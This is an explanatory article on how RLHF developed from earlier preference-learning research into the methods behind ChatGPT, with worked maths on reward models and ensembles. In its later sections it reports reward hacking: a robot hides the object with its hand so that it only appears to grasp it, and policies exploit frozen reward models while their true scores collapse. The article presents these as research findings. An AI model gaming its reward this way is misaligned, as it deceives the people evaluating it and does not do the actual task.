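# From preference-based training to ChatGPT: how far weaker AI models were used to train stronger ones

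## How people's comparisons become a training signal

According to one account of ChatGPT's origins, researchers first used a group of simpler AI models to train a stronger one. In this account, the practice grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which led to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

The last part of that story, that RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, is well supported. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the host Rob Wiblin calls it "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible". The first part is less clear, because "simpler models trained a stronger one" could describe at least four different arrangements. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how RLHF works.

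RLHF trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. A person looks at two answers, or two clips of a simulated robot moving, and picks the better one. A separate model learns to predict these choices, and developers use its predictions to train the system. The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't write down exactly.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that takes in a situation and picks an action. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature of a room and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it gradually comes to choose the actions that bring more reward, until it turns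 the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

A one-line formula computes the thermostat's reward at every step, but most things people want from a machine have no such formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that popularised the modern form of RLHF, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer could write a reward function over the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures the task, but the robot would then often find behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted.

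Having a person give the rewards directly would take too much time. Systems of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. Their contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. A thousand hours of play, cut into two-second clips and shown in pairs, would make 900,000 comparisons. At four seconds each, training one policy once would take a thousand hours of human viewing.

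A reward model reduces the number of outputs that people have to judge. It learns from their judgments of a small sample, then gives every other output a score that estimates how much people would like it. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

The set-up is simpler in one way with language models, because the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward is usually one number for that response. Developers typically build the reward model by adding a small output layer to an existing language model, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the separation of reward model and policy into a general plan: learn a reward function from the user's feedback, then train a policy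 to maximise it.

### From a choice to a number

Why ask for comparisons and not for marks out of ten? Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. The drawback is that a comparison contains no number, only the fact that A beat B. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

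$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the gap between the scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Elo ratings in chess are similar, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. For a video clip, Christiano and colleagues calculated *r* by adding up the predicted rewards over the clip's length.

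Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the developers look for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the choices:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \ln P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B, and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. When the person makes a clear choice, one of the two terms is zero, leaving the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to that choice.

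Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has size 0.27, and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The slope then has size 0.73, and training pushes the scores towards each other almost three times as strongly.

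People also misclick and misread. Under the plain formula, a large gap in scores makes one answer nearly certain, so a single mistaken answer produces a huge loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

The formula has weaknesses that allowing for errors does not fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that the formula does not account for ties. This weakness seems minor in practice, since Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good and then set μ to one half.

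No set of scores can fit circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With equal numbers of each choice, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50-50 odds for every pair. A single score also has to combine every quality being judged, so a safe but useless response gets a blend of the two judgments. According to the guide, longer responses also tend to score higher. These problems affect the policy too, because it will learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including longer responses.

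### The loop

Stripped of variations, RLHF is a loop of three steps:

1. The policy produces outputs, and people compare them. Sometimes people rank several outputs at once, which saves effort, since a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, using the loss above.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. With language models, developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

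People then compare fresh outputs from the improved policy. The comparisons are repeated because, after some training, the policy does things unlike anything people have judged so far, and the reward model's predictions for these are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward predictor (their term for the reward model) only to comparisons from the start of training, it performed poorly.

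*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same repetition for InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of instruction-following language models. In practice, most of the comparisons were between outputs from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

Descriptions of RLHF for language models often begin with an extra step, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers that people wrote. The reward model and the reinforcement learning follow. These are the "three steps" of InstructGPT. The first step teaches the model to answer questions, so that people have sensible answers to compare.

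### Who supplies the signal, and what carries it

No person takes part in the third step of the loop, reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, people ranked outputs on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, which then scored another model's outputs on a dataset of about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Taken alone, that stage can fairly be described as one model training another.

Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the policy to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers. It therefore helps to distinguish the source of the training signal, which is whoever or whatever decides which output is better, from its carrier, the model that learns from those decisions and scores more outputs than any person could.

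Researchers can change the source of the comparisons without changing the reward predictor's job. In some of their runs, Christiano and colleagues replaced the contractors' judgments with a scoring rule, using a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward in the underlying task.

The reward model still affects the training signal. People compare a few thousand outputs, and the reward model predicts, well or badly, how they would judge the rest. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The claim that weaker models trained a stronger one may therefore be right about what delivered the signal but wrong about its source, which was people's judgments.

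### Four meanings of "weaker models train a stronger one"

| Name | Arrangement | Source of the signal | Carrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | Several small reward models score one policy | People's comparisons | The reward models, with their scores averaged |
| Amplification | A person coordinates several copies of a model, and the next version learns from their joint answers | The person, through the way they split up questions and combine answers | The copies |
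| Small reward model | One reward model, smaller than the policy, scores it | People's comparisons | The reward model |
| Weak labels | A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model trains directly on the labels | The correct labels that trained the weak model | The weak model |

The closest match to the phrase "a group of simpler models" is an ensemble. Christiano and colleagues used one in 2017, fitting three reward predictors for each policy. All three learned from samples of the same pool of comparisons. Averaging them can make the estimate steadier, but it adds no new information about what people want.

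In amplification, the teacher is stronger than the student at every stage. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, passes these to copies of the model, and assembles a final answer, which the model then learns to produce unaided. The method depends on a person with several copies doing better than one copy alone, and "weak" in the title refers only to the separate members of this team.

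Amplification also has a different purpose from RLHF. It is for tasks too large for any one person to judge, whereas RLHF needs a person who can tell which of two outputs is better. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both papers, which may be one reason later accounts mix up the two ideas.

A small reward model is "weaker" than the policy it trains in the sense that it has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Parameter count is an unreliable measure of strength here because the policy writes text, while the reward model only scores it. A reward model can plausibly be smaller for the same reason that a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so whether a given reward model counts as small depends on which policy it is compared with.

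"Weaker" has a clear meaning only with weak labels, where both models do the same task and one does it worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment tests whether weak models can usefully train stronger ones, but it was published in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot have been one of the steps that led to ChatGPT.

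## Training machines from ratings and rankings before 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues placed their work in "a long line" of research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and listed ten papers from 2011 to 2016. The systems below come from that line of research, apart from one that Knox and Stone described in 2009. They are the natural place to look for an early group of simple models that trained a stronger one.

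### TAMER: a model of the trainer's approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. People watched a program play a game and pressed one key to approve of what it had just done, or another to disapprove. A model learned to predict the key presses, and at every step the program took the action with the highest predicted approval.

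The model was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state of the game. After a key press, the program adjusted the weights *w* to shrink its error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

Here *h* is the key press as a positive or negative number, *f* holds the features of the action, and α is a small step size. If the model predicts an approval of 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the weights change so that similar actions score higher. When the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer might have looked away.

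Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of many past actions earned a reward that arrives late. Knox and Stone avoided this problem by assuming that a trainer already considers later consequences, so the program only had to pick the action that would get the most immediate approval.

Knox and Stone had to allow for people's reaction time. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top, the program acted about every 0.15 seconds. They spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, or roughly three actions.

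Nine people used a method called TAMER to train Tetris programs by giving them feedback. On the trainers' third attempt, the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. A method that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, though they learned nothing in their first 500 games. The TAMER programs levelled off early, and most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think the program could get any better. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car programs, and the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

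### Ranking whole runs

Swarms of small robots are harder to train, because the designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can't write a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour. The method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) needed only an expert who could tell a better run from a worse one. The robot performs a run, the expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the robot learns a scoring function from the rankings. It then searches for a policy that scores well and uses it for the next run.

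To describe a run, the program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recorded the share of time the robot spent in each. The score was a weighted sum of these shares. Suppose the clusters are "wall ahead" with weight −1 and "open space" with weight 2. A run that spends 60% of its time facing walls scores −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, and a run that spends 20% of its time facing walls scores −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4. The fitting procedure looked for weights that put each preferred run at least 1 point ahead of the other run in its pair, with a penalty for every shortfall. This serves the same purpose as the Bradley-Terry formula without using probabilities.

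A cluster that no run has visited gets a weight of zero, so the score alone does not reward the robot for trying anything new. Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for runs unlike the earlier ones.

In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 runs on average with the learned score, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly, with no learned score to filter out poor candidates. On a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score cut the number of rankings by a factor of about ten. The expert in these tests was a program that ranked runs by a fixed rule, such as how close the robot came to the goal. The results support the claim that a learned score reduces the number of judgments needed, but they don't show how well people would provide those judgments.

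After a few rankings, many different sets of weights fit equally well, and the 2011 method settled on one of them. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, took this uncertainty into account when choosing the next run to show. For each candidate there are two cases: the expert will prefer it to the best run so far, or the expert will stay with the old one. APRIL fitted a set of weights for each case and calculated roughly

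$$\text{value} = p_{+}\,(w_{+} \cdot u_{\text{new}}) + p_{-}\,(w_{-} \cdot u_{\text{best}})$$

where *u* is the description of a run and *p* stands for an estimate of how likely each case is. The sum approximates how good the best run in hand will be once the expert has answered. The program showed the expert the candidate with the highest value.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy set drug doses over twelve months to keep both tumour size and toxicity low. A program again did the ranking in place of an expert. After about 15 rankings, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration and so starts with much more information.

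### Short clips and disagreeing models

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips that began from the same situation, arguing that short clips are easier for an expert to judge. Clips lasted ten to twenty steps in three of their tasks. In the fourth, balancing a bicycle, they lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding.

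Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. The computer sampled many policies that could be the target, given the answers so far, and at the end chose the most probable one. The method did not fit a separate reward model.

The computer used the same collection of policies to pick its questions. It drew two policies, ran both from one starting point, and showed the expert the two clips if they differed enough. Wilson and colleagues compared this to the method that *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed for learning from labelled examples. In that method, several models learn from the same data, and the next example to label is the one on which their predictions disagree most.

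One of the two toy problems in the 1992 paper was the high-low game, in which the learner must find a hidden threshold. Suppose the threshold lies between 0 and 100, and earlier answers have narrowed it to between 40 and 60. One committee member guesses 45 and another 55. Both predict that 30 is below the threshold and 80 is above it, so asking about either number would teach the learner nothing. They disagree about 50, and asking about it cuts the remaining range in half.

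Ten questions that each halve the range leave about a thousandth of it, while ten at random points leave about a sixth on average, because more and more of them fall outside the range still in doubt. Seung and colleagues found that the committee's error falls exponentially with the number of questions. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) then showed that two members are enough for the error to fall exponentially, if each question yields at least some minimum amount of information.

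Wilson and colleagues got mixed results from choosing questions carefully. A program with a hand-designed target policy gave all the answers. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by their slower, more selective rule worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The rule looked for the question whose answer would most change the computer's estimate of the target policy. Random choice often produced two clips that looked almost alike. Careful choice made little difference for a two-link swinging robot, where 25 random questions were enough, or for the bicycle.

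### Ratings where the model is unsure

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, went back to numerical ratings. They accepted that people judge better by comparison, but pointed out that a choice between two runs gives at most one bit of information. Psychological experiments suggest that people can transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a simple stimulus, enough to tell apart roughly 3 to 15 levels. To deal with noisy ratings, they modelled the noise. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons, but they were working with very short clips, which may be harder to rate than a finished attempt at a task.

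The reward model of Daniel and colleagues was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its own uncertainty. The uncertainty is small for attempts that resemble rated ones and grows with distance from them. After each round of practice, the program picked out the most promising attempt. It asked for a rating only if

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta}} > \lambda$$

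where σ is the model's uncertainty about that attempt, √β is the typical noise in the ratings, and λ is a threshold that the researchers set. In a simulated test, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings at a moderate cost in performance.

They then tried the method on a real robot arm with a five-fingered hand. The robot had to pick up a small box filled with metal bars without using a camera or changing the box's orientation. It learned to do this in all three trials of 150 grasps, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings from a person. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed and performance dropped, and the program requested more ratings as the robot moved to a different grip.

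The researchers also wrote a simple reward by hand, based on total finger force. With it, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it level. The robot also learned to grasp a wooden pestle using the reward model from the first trial, with no new ratings. This is early evidence that a learned reward can carry over to a similar task.

### One learned reward or several

| System | Judgment | Who judged | What the system learned from the judgments |
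| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER, 2009 | Key presses during play | People | One model of approval |
| Preference-based policy learning, 2011 | Rankings of whole runs | A program | One scoring function |
| APRIL, 2012 | Each new run against the best so far | A program | Two sets of weights for each candidate run |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Choices between two short clips | A program | Many possible target policies, and no separate reward model |
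| Active reward learning, 2014 | Numerical ratings of attempts | A person on the real robot, mostly a program in simulation | One reward model |

None of these systems trained a policy on the combined scores of several reward models. APRIL comes closest, but it used one set of weights to score the new run and another to score the old one, rather than scoring the same run with both. Wilson and colleagues used a group of models, but these were candidates for the final policy, and the researchers used disagreement among them to choose what to ask the expert.

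The 1992 committee likewise chose questions and did not answer them. Its members were all learners, and the labels came from outside.

Christiano and colleagues say that their way of collecting comparisons "closely follows" Wilson and colleagues, and that they chose clips by the reward model's uncertainty, as Daniel and colleagues had. They estimated that uncertainty from the spread of predictions across their three reward predictors, which is very close to query by committee, a method from 1992. But they don't mention query by committee in their review of earlier work or in their description of this step, so the similarity is one of method rather than evidence of direct influence. The closest thing to a link is through Wilson and colleagues, who cited query by committee as a way to choose questions, not to supply a training signal.

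### What kept these systems small

In most of the systems, including those of Knox and Stone, Wilson and colleagues, and Daniel and colleagues, a person decided in advance which features of a situation mattered. Daniel and colleagues' reward model used only the forces at the robot's fingertips. APRIL built its features by clustering the robot's own readings, so Christiano and colleagues' description of them as hand-coded isn't quite right. The number of clusters grows exponentially as they become finer, which Akrour and colleagues called the main limitation of their approach. Recording only the share of time spent in each cluster also loses the order of events, so a robot that approaches the goal and then leaves gets the same score as one that does the reverse.

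The machines were also simple. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the continuous tasks in this line of Akrour's work had four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, compared with dozens in their own simulated robots. The policies in APRIL's tests took two numbers as input and produced one. TAMER did not handle complex visual input until *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended it to high-dimensional state spaces.

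Judging whole runs also wasted the expert's time. A ranking gives one bit of information however long the run was, and Akrour and colleagues noted in 2011 that an expert might dislike only part of it. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times as much human time.

Another problem with TAMER was that it improved only while a trainer watched, though it could keep playing after the trainer left. That was acceptable for three games of Tetris, but not for tasks that take thousands of hours of practice. Daniel and colleagues' robot could practise against its reward model between ratings, and a person rated between 4% and 18% of its grasps.

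## Three small reward models train one agent, 2017

By 2017, neural networks could learn Atari games directly from the pixels on the screen, but they needed a game score and thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, used the same kind of network and replaced the score with people's comparisons of the agent's behavior. An ensemble of three reward predictors learned from these comparisons and supplied the reward used to train the policy.

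### Three processes at once

The system ran the three steps of the RLHF loop at the same time, with the policy practising while people compared clips of its behaviour and the predictors trained on their answers. A program chose the pairs of clips and discarded a pair if the person answered "can't tell".

The reward for the same action could change during training, so the team used algorithms that adjust the policy directly and cope fairly well with such changes. They chose trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for the games.

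The team needed a usable predictor early but had to save some comparisons for behaviour that would only appear later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. After *T* steps of training, the rate of new comparisons was proportional to 2,000,000/(*T* + 2,000,000), so it fell to half its initial rate after two million steps and a quarter after six million. In the games, the first 500 comparisons came from random play, and the predictors trained on them before the policy began to learn.

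Simulators can also reveal the goal. Many restart when the robot falls over, which by itself teaches the policy that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screens, so that the policy could learn the goal only from the comparisons.

The contractors who compared the clips got a short description of each task and were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the better clip was the one where the robot's centre moved further to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker. Contractors who judged a game first played it for five minutes, because short clips are hard to follow for someone who has never seen the game.

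### Combining three predictors into one reward

The three predictors had the same design but learned from different samples of the comparisons. With 700 comparisons, each predictor's sample was drawn by picking at random from the full pool 700 times, so some comparisons came up several times. On average a fraction (1 − 1/700)⁷⁰⁰, or about 37%, never came up, so each predictor learned from roughly 440 different comparisons.

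The team held out the same fraction of the data, 1/e, to check each predictor for overfitting, or memorising the training comparisons instead of learning a general pattern. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Averaging the raw outputs would not work well, because the comparisons do not fix where a predictor's scale starts. Suppose three predictors score the same moment of play:

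| Predictor | Raw score | Its usual average | Its usual spread | Normalized score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The raw scores average 3.1, mostly because the first predictor's scores are large. Subtracting each predictor's usual average and dividing by its spread puts all three on one scale, and the normalized scores average 0.5. Christiano and colleagues normalized each predictor's scores separately and then averaged them. They also gave the final reward a fixed spread, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games.

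### Choosing questions by disagreement

The program drew ten candidate pairs for every pair it showed to a person. It kept those on which the three predictors' estimates of the person's choice varied most.

Suppose the predictors give these probabilities that a person will prefer the left clip:

| Pair | First | Second | Third | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.0017 |
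| B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.0867 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For pair C the distances are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, their squares add up to 0.26, and a third of that is 0.0867. The program would show pair C to a person. Whatever the answer, at least one predictor will be badly wrong and will change a lot.

Pair B is also uncertain, but here all three predictors rate the clips about equally, so a person's answer would do little to show which predictor is right. A method with one predictor could not tell B and C apart, since it would give only a probability near one half for each.

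Votes can also be counted. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses the variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of predictors that favour one clip. Pair C has two votes against one, which gives 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.22, while A and B are unanimous and score zero. With three predictors, every split vote scores 0.22, so this method can separate split pairs from unanimous ones but can't rank the split ones.

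### How small the predictors were

Christiano and colleagues did not publish parameter counts, but we can estimate them from the layer sizes in their appendix. The Atari predictor took in four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels and passed them through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image to detect patterns. A layer of 64 units followed, and the network then output a single number. The policy used the design that Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, with three wider convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units.

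A filter has one weight for every input it covers, plus one constant. The predictor's first layer has 16 filters of 7 by 7 pixels over four images, so it has 16 × (7 × 7 × 4 + 1) = 3,152 parameters. The same calculation for every layer gives:

| Layer | One reward predictor | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 3,152 | 8,224 |
| Second convolution | 6,416 | 32,832 |
| Third convolution | 2,320 | 36,928 |
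| Fourth convolution | 2,320 | (none) |
| Large hidden layer | 50,240 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 65 | 9,747 |
| Total | 64,513 | 1,693,875 |

The policy was about 26 times as large as one predictor and almost nine times as large as all three together.

The estimate assumes that the convolutions are unpadded, so the filters never reach past the edge of the image, and that the policy chooses among 18 joystick actions and has one extra output that estimates future reward. The padding affects the estimate more than the outputs do. With padding in both networks, the predictor would have about 215,000 parameters and the policy about 4.05 million, or about 19 times as many.

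The robot predictors were still smaller, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Hopper has 11 state values and three action values, so its predictor would have had about 5,200 parameters. Christiano and colleagues did not give the size of the robot policies, so we cannot calculate how much larger or smaller the predictors were.

### Results on robots and games

The first tests used tasks that already had a scoring rule. The policy never saw the rule, but the researchers could use it to measure how well the policy did. They compared training on the true reward, on people's comparisons of clips, and on comparisons from a program that judged clips by the true reward.

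On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward.

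People's comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's, depending on the task, but on Ant, a four-legged robot, people did clearly better. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first, which was a more useful hint than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and the results were often similar to those from about 3,300 comparisons by the program:

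| Game | Result |
| --- | --- |
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 comparisons from the program matched or came close to true-reward training |
| Seaquest | The program's comparisons nearly matched true-reward training in the end, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | The same with the program's comparisons, but with people's the policy never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The program's comparisons never matched true-reward training, though the policy improved substantially |
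| Enduro | People's comparisons beat true-reward training |

In the driving game Enduro, the player earns points by overtaking other cars. A policy that starts by acting at random hardly ever overtakes one, so it has few points to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips where the car was making progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from much earlier.

On Qbert, the agent did worse with human comparisons than with the program's. The predictors had the same design, and only the source of the comparisons changed. Christiano and colleagues thought that short Qbert clips might be too confusing to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. That is harsher than the paper, which reports scores of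 20 to 50 for the Breakout policies trained on the program's comparisons.

The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, while the other curves average five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games, so small gaps between people and the program mean little. In two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

The method saved a lot of human time, although the published figures differ. The conference version of Christiano and colleagues' abstract and DeepMind's announcement both put the share of behaviour that people reviewed at about 0.1%. For the Atari games, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55%, which is closer to the "less than 1%" in the other version of the abstract. Training took about a day and cost roughly $25 in computing, while five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US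 minimum wage. At those prices, cutting the number of comparisons further would not have saved much.

### Goals with no scoring rule

The best-known behaviour the team taught without a scoring rule is a backflip. The researchers used 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time to train Hopper to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the result was "a lot less elegant".

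The researchers used 800 comparisons to train Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300 more, they trained an Enduro policy to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background confused it. They gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves, so these results don't show that contractors could have taught the same things. There was no true reward to measure against, so the evidence is mainly video of the trained policies.

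In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. The predictors had correctly learned what people approved of, but the people had misjudged what they saw. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help them judge depth.

### What happened when the feedback stopped early

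In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, when the policy could barely play. In Pong, some policies trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Leike and colleagues attributed the rallies to the predictor's guesses about situations that nobody had judged. When a guess was too high, the policy learned to seek out that situation, and no new comparisons came in to correct the mistake.

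A follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, shows that a well-trained reward model can fail in the same way. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. The frozen models never did significantly better than models that were still learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The policies found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. The researchers saw this happen persistently only with frozen reward models.

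In these games, reward models that worked well while feedback continued could train the agent poorly once the feedback stopped, which matters for the idea of using simple models to train a stronger one.

### What the ensemble added

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time and trained again, using the program's comparisons. Two of these tests, known as ablations, concern the ensemble:

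| Version | Reward predictors | Choice of clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | Three, averaged | By disagreement |
| "Random queries" | Three, averaged | Random |
| "No ensemble" | One | Random |

A single predictor provides no disagreement to measure, so the "no ensemble" version had to choose its clips at random. It therefore differs from the full method in both averaging and clip choice, and either could explain a difference in results. The fair test of averaging is to compare "no ensemble" with "random queries", because only the number of predictors differs between them. The researchers plotted both versions but did not discuss this comparison in their text.

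The 2017 paper called its use of disagreement to choose clips "a crude approximation" to the value of a question, and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues, who included three of the 2017 authors, later went back to choosing clips at random. They found that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates did no better than random choice in their Atari games and slowed down updates to the reward model.

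A later benchmark gave stronger evidence for choosing clips by disagreement. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of choosing clips on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs for each. Choosing by ensemble disagreement beat random choice, as did choosing by entropy, which picks the pairs where a single predictor's estimate is closest to 50-50, like pair B in the example above. Picking clips as different from one another as possible did no better than random choice and took longer.

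Lee and colleagues also found that the uncertain pairs produced more ties but still led to better policies. A tie is informative if the predictors had expected one clip to be clearly better.

B-Pref provides limited evidence about the 2017 system. All its teachers were programs, some of which made deliberate mistakes or gave the most weight to the end of a clip. It compared ways to choose clips on only one robot. According to the appendix, the researchers used three reward models to make learning more stable, so the benchmark tested how to choose questions but not whether three models are better than one.

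Even so, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because of the benchmark's results. Other tests suggest that the benefit depends on how many comparisons are available. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), disagreement beat random choice on a simulated running robot, and its advantage was larger when training began with 50 comparisons than with 25 or 100. Probably 25 are too few to train predictors whose disagreement is informative, while 100 chosen at random are already enough for a good reward model.

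The length of the clips may matter more than which clips people compare. In the 2017 robot tests, reaching the same result took far more comparisons with single frames than with clips. The predictors learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, and people needed time to understand even a very short clip. The team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in step with clip length. Experiments for *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several people with different preferences, suggested the same. Choosing uncertain pairs brought a modest gain, but random choice recovered most of the achievable performance, and the amount of behaviour in each question mattered much more.

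### How well the 2017 system matches the claim

In the Atari runs, three small networks produced all the reward that the policy learned from. Together they had about a ninth as many parameters as the policy. If "simple" means small, these runs match the ensemble version of the claim quite closely, since a group of simpler models trained a larger one.

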